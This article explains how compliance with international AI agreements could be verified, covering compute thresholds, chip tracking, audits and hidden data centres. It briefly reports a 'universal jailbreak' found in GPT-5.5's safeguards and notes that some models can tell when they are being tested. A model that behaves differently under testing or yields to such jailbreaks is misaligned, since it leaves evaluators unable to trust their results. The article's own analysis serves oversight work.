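# Verifying Compliance with AI Agreements: Deeper Monitoring and the Role of Non-State Actors

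## What it means to verify an agreement on AI

An agreement on AI is a shared commitment about how its parties will develop or use artificial intelligence. States can make these agreements with each other, and companies can sign them too, as six American firms did with the White House Accord of September 2026. Some agreements are legally binding, including treaties, which are made between states, but many are not. Under most of these agreements, a party that holds back or discloses information as promised is at a disadvantage to one that secretly does not, so each party wants a way to know what the others are doing.

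*Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief by independent scientists, describes how a verification system can catch violations, deter them, and let compliant parties show that they comply. A state that keeps its word gains about as much from a working system as its suspicious rival does, because without one it cannot prove its compliance and the rival will plan for the worst.

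### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does. Verification means judging from that information whether the party complies. Enforcement means punishing a breach, and somebody else usually does it.

Iran's nuclear programme shows that these steps can happen more than a year apart and fall to different bodies. From 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, took samples and examined records in Iran. In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its obligations. The IAEA had no power to impose penalties, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions fifteen months later.

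The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification more loosely, as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. This definition does not separate collecting evidence from judging it, which is harmless when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is ambiguous, someone has to decide whether an odd reading from a data centre points to a hidden project or a broken cooling pump, and better measurements will not always settle the question.

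The prover is the party that must show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks. In an agreement between two rival states, each state plays both roles. The prover normally starts by declaring what it has and what it has done with it. Most of the verifier's work is trying to find falsehoods in that declaration.

### How arms control does it

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026, based its verification on declarations and inspections. Twice a year, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and serial numbers, and it reported changes in between. Each side could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The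 host could cover the warheads to hide their design while still allowing the count. Inspectors saw only a small sample of the arsenal, but lying about any missile was risky because the host did not know in advance which one they would choose.

States also monitor each other from outside with satellites, radar and signals intelligence, which are known in arms control as national technical means. They don't require the other state's permission, and since the 1970s treaties between the superpowers have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's. They work well for large outdoor objects such as missile silos. They also keep working when cooperation fails, as it did under New START. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

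The IAEA, by contrast, is a permanent inspectorate that belongs to neither side. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to it, and its inspectors weigh, sample, seal and film that material to confirm that none has gone missing. The agency tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, in time for others to react. But these checks could miss activity that a state had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency has since also checked whether declarations are complete, which is much harder to establish than whether they are correct. A new protocol in 1997 gave its inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

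### Where AI differs

Computing power is the nearest thing AI has to plutonium. Developers train and run their systems on AI chips, which are specialised processors such as the graphics processors in data centres. During training, the chips use data to compute a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. Chips then run the finished model to produce answers, which is called inference. The size of either job is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number.

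The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a good case for starting verification with chips. Advanced models need enormous amounts of computation, and the amount used for training has doubled about every six months over a decade. The hardware sits in large clusters that are hard to hide. It can also be counted, and suppliers can withhold it, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm once it has spread. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the consent of few parties.

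The analogy with arms control fails where arms control is strongest, in the physical detection of prohibited material. Instruments can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium because the two differ physically. But a chip used to train a forbidden model last month is physically the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The same chips are used for permitted and forbidden work, often in the same building and on the same day. A verifier who counts chips can therefore learn what a party was able to do, but not whether it complied with the agreement.

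Examining the trained model does not help a verifier much either. The Board considers current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings too weak to support reliable claims to outsiders. The model is also a file that is easy to copy and move, so finding and closing the offending data centre does not undo the breach. The Board does think verifiers can check some things now or soon, including how much computing power a party has, how it divides that power between training and inference, where the chips are, where training data came from and whether a developer followed its safety tests. The evidence could come from human auditors, records that are hard to falsify, the hardware itself or employees who are legally protected when they speak up. Each of these sources may also reveal more to a rival than the agreement requires.

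### Agreements and talks in late 2026

No treaty limits how far or how fast anyone may develop AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit training, and it lets states exclude their national security work.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had just held their first dialogue on AI. According to a Taiwanese news report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網), Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the dialogue, and the next round is being prepared within the framework the two countries use for trade talks. At the end of that month, both governments confirmed that they would continue the dialogue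 and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and Beijing uses "AI".

An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to tell, so it is not verification, but building one would give governments practice at some of the same tasks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What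 to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would define an "incident" at all, and who would sit at each end of the line. Anyone drafting a duty to declare training runs would have to answer similar questions.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the result sounds more like arms control. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. A verifier would not know where to start with this agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reproduces remarks in which Bessent describes two different commitments in one sentence, first applying the rule to "any military decisions" that AI makes and then barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that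 no written statement from the talks contains either commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

The presidents met before the second round of the dialogue, which the two governments set for 27 November, 聯合新聞網 reported. Expectations for the round were low. Bessent had spoken of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist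 regulation" of the technology.

Long lead times are a reason to start work on verification before any government wants a treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware, so governments that waited until they wanted a treaty would have to use cruder tools. Verification may also help bring about agreements. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, suggest that it could widen the range of things on which the two countries can cooperate, since each would be more confident that the other was keeping its side. They want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and they divide the ways of checking into oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They concede that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more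 research and testing.

### A running example

Suppose two states agree to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is illustrative but has a precedent. A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration has since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than that amount.

How long such a run takes depends on the hardware. Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as the most advanced chip that China can buy under American licences, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Real runs fall well short of the maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. A reasonable figure for useful work is 4 x 10^14 FLOP per second. For a cluster of 100,000 such chips:

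- 100,000 x 4 x 10^14 = 4 x 10^19 FLOP per second for the whole cluster
- 10^26 / (4 x 10^19) = 2.5 x 10^6 seconds
- 2.5 x 10^6 / 86,400 seconds in a day = about 29 days

If efficiency stays the same, a tenth of the chips would need ten times as long, about 290 days, and a million chips would finish in under three days. A verifier who looks only for very large clusters will miss a violator who uses fewer chips for longer.

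An accurate count of chips is not enough to verify compliance. Over a full year, the 100,000 chips can do about 1.3 x 10^27 FLOP, enough for twelve training runs at the threshold. A state could declare every chip it owns, overstate its inference work by 8% of that total, and use the difference for a complete undeclared training run.

The agreement allows all training. A state breaks it by omitting a run from its declaration or by describing one falsely, for instance as a smaller run or as inference, so the IAEA's two tests, completeness and correctness, apply here too. The drafters would also have to address less clear-cut cases. A developer might split one run into two parts of 6 x 10^25 FLOP, each below the threshold. It might also rent chips in a third country, a loophole that the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns about. Export controls already face the same problem, and in November the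 US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.

The Board describes a similar scheme, in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and data-centre companies check the notice before giving developers access to the chips. It considers the idea technically feasible and leaves the political questions to others. Between two rival states, though, each data-centre company answers to one of the governments under suspicion, so its approval of a notice proves little to the other government.

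The value of such an agreement depends on how much each state can check about the other. A state may be able to confirm only that a data centre exists, or also that its chips did the declared work, or even that the resulting model has a particular property. The agreement's value also depends on who besides the two states is subject to checks or carries them out. Companies perform most of the large training runs, and an auditor, an employee or an outside researcher may notice an undeclared run before any government does.

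## How deep monitoring can go

Monitoring is deeper when the verifier can check more specific claims. In the running example, two states must declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. A satellite image can confirm that a data centre exists, but it shows almost nothing about what the chips inside did last month. The table lists six depths of monitoring for one site.

| Depth | A claim the verifier might check | Possible evidence |
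|---|---|---|
| Site | There is a data centre here | Satellite images, intelligence |
| Number of chips | It holds 100,000 H200s | Inspections, sales records |
| Kind of workload | The chips served customers in March and trained nothing | Power use |
| Particular run | This run used 8 x 10^25 FLOP and produced this model | Recorded network traffic, re-execution of samples, signed reports from the chips |
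| Properties of the model | The model scores below an agreed limit on a test of hacking skill | Tests, or proofs that keep the weights secret |
| Use after release | The model now serving customers is the one that passed the test | Tamper-evident logs, repeated tests |

The hardest step in monitoring is going from counting chips to knowing what they computed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations.

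A verifier can sometimes skip a level, since anyone with an internet connection can test a public model without knowing where its chips are. But a finding at a deeper level covers only what the prover has made available. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, list what such tests would miss. A state might run a disinformation operation on a model that it never offers to the public. It might also recognise the tester's questions or internet address and supply harmless answers. The answers also reveal little about how the developer trained the model.

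### Precision, frequency and cheating

A deep check can still be a poor one, for example because it is imprecise. A verifier might use power readings to estimate what kind of work the chips did, which a chip count cannot show, but only within a margin of error. In the running example, 8% of the cluster's yearly capacity is enough for a complete undeclared run, so an estimate that could be off by 10% would not rule one out.

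How often the verifier visits also matters. The example run takes about a month, so a verifier who visits every quarter could miss it. Records that accumulate between visits would help, provided the prover cannot alter them.

Checks also differ in how well they work when the prover is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into AI chips could give the clearest view of what the chips do, but they expect that hackers could defeat the current versions. An inspector who counts chips by hand learns far less, but the prover can't fool her by changing the software.

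### Four claims that add up to compliance

Baker and colleagues work out which claims a verifier would have to confirm to conclude that a state had complied. They started from a framework used by the IAEA and adapted it to computing. It covers only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They divide the job into four subgoals:

- 1.A: The prover really did the training, inference or other work that it declared.
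- 1.B: The declared work obeys the rules.
- 2.A: The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- 2.B: There are no large undeclared clusters, whether inside known data centres or elsewhere.

These are enough because together they rule out every possible large violation. A declared computation could be falsely described, which 1.A rules out, or truthfully described but against the rules, which 1.B rules out. An undeclared computation could have run on declared chips, which 2.A rules out, or on undeclared ones, which 2.B rules out. In practice a verifier will never be certain of all four, and Baker and colleagues suggest that it might settle for about 90% confidence.

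Dropping any one of the four checks leaves a gap. Without 1.A, for instance, a state could pass off training as inference, and the other three checks would not detect this.

The subgoals also require different depths of monitoring. To find undeclared clusters, the verifier looks at sites and chip counts. To rule out extra work on declared chips, it has to account for their time, and to confirm the description of a run, it has to examine that run. Checking whether the work obeys the rules may require looking at the model's properties or how it is used. In the running example this last check is easy, because the agreement doesn't forbid any training.

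Verification is so demanding because it can require proof that something did not happen. Some claims need less monitoring. For example, a state that only wants to prove that it trained a certain model in a certain way does not have to show that it has no hidden data centres.

### The weakest link

Suppose a verifier would catch a false description 95% of the time, a broken rule 90% of the time, extra work on declared chips 80% of the time and a hidden cluster 40% of the time. These figures are invented. A rational cheat would choose the hidden cluster, so the verifier's chance of catching it is about 40%, not the 76% average of the four figures.

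Improving the 95% to 99% would therefore achieve nothing. A second way of looking for hidden clusters, also with a 40% success rate, would raise the overall figure to 64% if the two methods failed independently, since a cheat would have a 36% chance of escaping both (0.6 x 0.6). Baker and colleagues recommend this kind of redundancy. They describe six "layers" of verification, ranging from chip features to whistleblower programmes, and think each could eventually cover all four subgoals by itself. They say cheats will probably be able to circumvent the layers based on chips and outside devices until much more research is done.

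Baker and colleagues note an exception to the weakest-link rule. A state could do half of a secret run on declared chips and half on a hidden cluster, so that neither breach is large. Whether this helps the state depends on how quickly detection gets harder as breaches shrink. If the verifier's chances of detecting the two halves fell to 20% and 10%, it would catch the state 28% of the time (1 - 0.8 x 0.9), again assuming independence. If they fell only to 60% and 30%, it would catch the state 72% of the time, and splitting the run would have been a mistake.

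Their remedy is to look for breaches smaller than the ones that matter, for example by halving the threshold each time the verification goal is split in two. Each of the four subgoals then has a quarter of the original threshold. If a state divides 10^26 FLOP among four kinds of breach, at least one will involve 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP or more. But that is only 2% of what the example cluster can do in a year, and methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish such a small discrepancy from noise.

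The rule also assumes that all ways of cheating take about the same amount of money and time. A secret site for thousands of chips is expensive and slow to build, so a state in a hurry might accept a greater risk of detection and use the chips it already has.

### What different rules require

A chip registry requires the shallowest monitoring of any rule governments might adopt. The verifier has to confirm only where the chips are and how many there are, not what they compute. Even this is difficult in practice. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, already has to check where exported chips end up. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the bureau was struggling in July 2026 to carry out its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. The $450 million the Trump administration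 requested for the next fiscal year would not fully solve the problem.

A cap on training requires the verifier to look at particular runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted an agreement that includes such a cap. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the advance towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely. A common estimate of the computation in a run is six FLOP for each weight in the model for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. A developer who declared only half the tokens would seem to have used half the computation, so the verifier would need to confirm the description of the run as well as the total computation.

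If developers must test models before release, the verifier has to know what a model can do and whether the released model and its safeguards are the same ones that were tested. The second question has already caused trouble between a company and a friendly government. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Within six hours, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting the model to answer requests that it should refuse. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed this, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version, which was the one released to the public.

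Testing before release also leaves out models that a developer uses only internally. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, includes an example of a stricter rule, under which every system needs approval before any deployment, even inside the company. To enforce this, a verifier would have to know about every model running on the developer's chips. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong wants checks to continue after release, with tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

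### Research bans

A ban on some kinds of AI research is much harder to verify, because the forbidden work can be done on a very small scale. The MIRI draft includes one because better algorithms and data would otherwise keep advancing AI under a cap on computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with such a ban, but leaves open exactly what it should prohibit.

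Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of those innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total, which is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold in the running example. Eight chips fit in a single server and, at the efficiency assumed in that example, would do that much work in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

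Baker and colleagues' four subgoals do not help verify a research ban. They concern thousands of chips running for months, so a state could satisfy all four and still break the ban.

There are some reasons for optimism. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Researchers who want to know whether an idea will improve a leading model therefore need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. They are also few. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of those who matter to frontier development, though the figure depends heavily on who is counted. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, and calls this speculative. I expect his guess to hold better for companies and academics than for a secret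 government project, whose researchers would have little reason to fear prosecution at home.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. He marks five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, as useful but not verification in the usual sense. He trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to find covert projects. For known companies, he prefers automated checks, such as AI systems that review code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors do not have to read trade secrets.

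One of the more promising proposals is for inspectors to review the code for every big training run on monitored chips, looking for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A covert group might invent a training method on a small hidden cluster and then want a large one to make full use of it. The group could still invent the method under this proposal, but it would have trouble using it on the largest clusters. The check fails if the group has a large hidden cluster of its own.

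Inspectors could also test models for improvements that the permitted computing power and known methods do not explain. A surprising score would be weak evidence of a violation, enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation, because nobody can yet predict a model's capabilities very well from what went into it, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

Automation could make monitoring harder. A secret project today needs both chips and rare experts, and either may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, the project will need only chips. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for a research ban, and he is uncertain how easily countries could verify such a ban. Even with better instruments, inspectors would have to decide whether a piece of research falls under the ban, and its eventual effects are hard to predict.

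### Sorting checks by method and by confidence

Depth describes what a verifier can learn. Shih and colleagues group approaches by how the verifier learns it, into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. Oversight seems to rely on people with access, such as inspectors, while infrastructure seems to rely on equipment in and around data centres. An article in Lawfare explains the idea behind proof, which is that one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with evidence that it used the right program and the right data.

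Each approach can work at several depths. An inspector can count chips or interview the people who tested a model, and a proof can concern a training run or a test score. But a proof covers only the data the prover supplies, so even a perfect one cannot rule out a hidden data centre. The approaches also take different amounts of preparation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new infrastructure.

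Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits of AI companies by how much confidence they justify. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and is also an author of the RAND paper. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
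|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | Available |
| AAL-2 | Spend months checking samples of records, repeating company tests and interviewing staff | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the whole company for years, with access to all models and records of computing use | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
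| AAL-4 | Monitor continuously with several independent teams, verified hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments that would have had to begin soon after January, when Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Cost is a smaller obstacle, because large AI projects cost billions of dollars. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

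The AALs mostly measure resistance to cheating, so a higher level does not necessarily mean deeper monitoring. An AAL-1 auditor can already test a model for dangerous abilities, which is a deep check, but must trust the company about which other models exist. Auditors can expect to find major undisclosed training runs only at AAL-3.

An AAL-3 audit could conclude that a company had done no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold, which is nearly what the states in the running example want to know. But Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party that expects the company to exploit every opportunity to deceive would not rely on that conclusion when the stakes were very high. A rival state is likely to be that sceptical. They therefore designed AAL-4 to be "treaty-grade" and suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may eventually require it. Even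 an AAL-4 audit starts from a known company, though, and a state also has to worry about clusters that don't belong to any known company.

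## Finding chips that nobody declared

An inspector who checks a declared data centre knows where to go and what she should find there. To confirm that a state has no undeclared data centre, she would have to look everywhere one could be, and even then she could report only that she had found nothing. How much that should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden data centre. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden cluster. If its search had a 40% chance of finding such a cluster, finding nothing should lower the government's estimate only to 13%. If the search had a 95% chance, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

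A verifier can look for the buildings, or it can follow the chips from the factory and see whether any go missing.

### Looking for buildings

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of power and a lot of cooling equipment, and both are visible from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how these signs weaken as sites get smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The H200s in the running example are about as fast, so that cluster has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table adds how long a site of each size would take to finish a training run at the efficiency assumed in the example.

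| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs from outside | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, often publicly reported | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like a hospital's or hotel's | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 290 days |

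A 10,000-chip site can be identified by its cooling towers. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. A 1,000-chip site doesn't need one. In a test of software for recognising data centres, the researcher Joshua Clymer found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single open study is a weak basis for a detection limit, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, set about the same limit based on judgement rather than measurement.

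Electricity records offer a second clue. A data centre draws the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady 10 MW load is a reason to look at a site but doesn't show that it is a data centre. A 100 kW load doesn't stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The records are most useful in combination with satellite images, since a building may look ordinary but use far too much power for its apparent purpose. But the verifier needs the cooperation of the power company, which operates under the rival government. A state that wants to hide a site can also generate its own electricity.

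Other sensors have narrower uses. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Seismic sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even underground, but only at close range, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular site rather than for searching a whole country. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the data centre.

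All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

For the running example, this is nearly good enough. A violator with 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier can ignore sites that small unless the violator links many of them. But the MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips can reach in a month. Agreements with high thresholds may also have to lower them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the verifier would have to find sites that satellites can't distinguish from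 a hotel.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to find, and that improvements in distributed training will let many small sites work together as one large one. Chips are also closer to what an agreement regulates, and very few companies can make them. They would still have verifiers watch for data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

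Besides TSMC's chip factories, several other points in the supply chain depend on one or a few companies. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins an AI chip to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier could compare these companies' records. If the memory makers had sold enough for a million chips and the chip makers reported 900,000, somebody would have to explain the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten expect nobody to be able to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years, and if tracking failed, governments could stop production.

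China has a second supply chain, though. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese factories before it believed that figure, and China would want the same access to the American supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

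Once a chip leaves the factory, a registry has to record where it goes. Under the MIRI draft, each state would list the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above a certain size, and update the list every 90 days. The state would give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction. Otherwise, a state could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

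Inspectors can then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately because it requires no new technology, but inspectors would need access to the sites. Simple deception could also defeat the inspections. American prosecutors allege that one smuggling network used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but inspectors should switch on a few of the machines they count to check that they work.

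A count of chips must also be compared with other records, such as imports, to reveal missing ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company counted every processor Megaspeed deployed, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang's statement could be true and still leave about 50,000 imported processors without a known location. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of companies subject to export restrictions in November.

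### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A verifier can check a chip's location without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. A chip in Beijing therefore can't appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, provided the server measuring the delay is near Kuala Lumpur.

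The scheme works only if the secret key stays on the chip. If the owner extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the replies while the chip works in Beijing. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. The owner can also disconnect the chip, and then the verifier doesn't know whether it is hidden, broken or switched off. But the method reveals very little, since the verifier learns only the chip's rough location and nobody has to enter the building.

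Nvidia already has a product of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, though the company built it to manage data centres. It has been generally available since May 2026. The data-centre operator installs a program on its own servers, and the program reports on the chips to Nvidia. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* described how the software estimates which country a chip is in by combining signed data from the chip with the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia supports the cryptographic check of a chip's identity and configuration only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The check does not cover the H200s in the running example, which are from the generation before Blackwell.

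Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was voluntary until November 2026, when the company began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not said what happens to customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits. Nobody outside the company has published evidence that the software would catch a customer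 trying to deceive it.

The US Congress may soon make something similar compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that it would also oblige chip makers to pass on credible information about diverted chips. The act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that such tracking was untested and possibly infeasible.

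These measures serve American export controls, and two rival states could not adopt them unchanged for an agreement. They don't cover chips that stay in the United States, the ones China would most want to know about. They also send the data to an American company, which China would have little reason to trust. Still, if exporters install the software on millions of chips, governments will learn how often it gives false alarms and how people get around it.

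### Chips sold before the registry

Scher and Thiergart's argument is strongest for future chips, because many chips would already be in use when a registry began in 2027. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect further work to trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten of the example clusters. Fewer chips have been traced to a building. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold 15% of the total, although it looked only for the largest ones.

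The accounts contain errors of about the same size. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract one company's chips from its category for other owners, which had inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents. An official registry with access to company records would be more accurate, but a verifier would not want to accuse a state of hiding a million chips based only on a difference between totals.

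Smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips can go missing when governments are already trying to control them. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its first method started with court cases and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI lowered this number to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrived at 530,000. Its second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each might sell in a year, then added chips that bypass the dealers, for a total of 700,000.

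The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on uncertain assumptions. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, so Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. On the dealer side, it assumed that most dealers sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It took much of the dealer method from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, but called the data on sellers' stock patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

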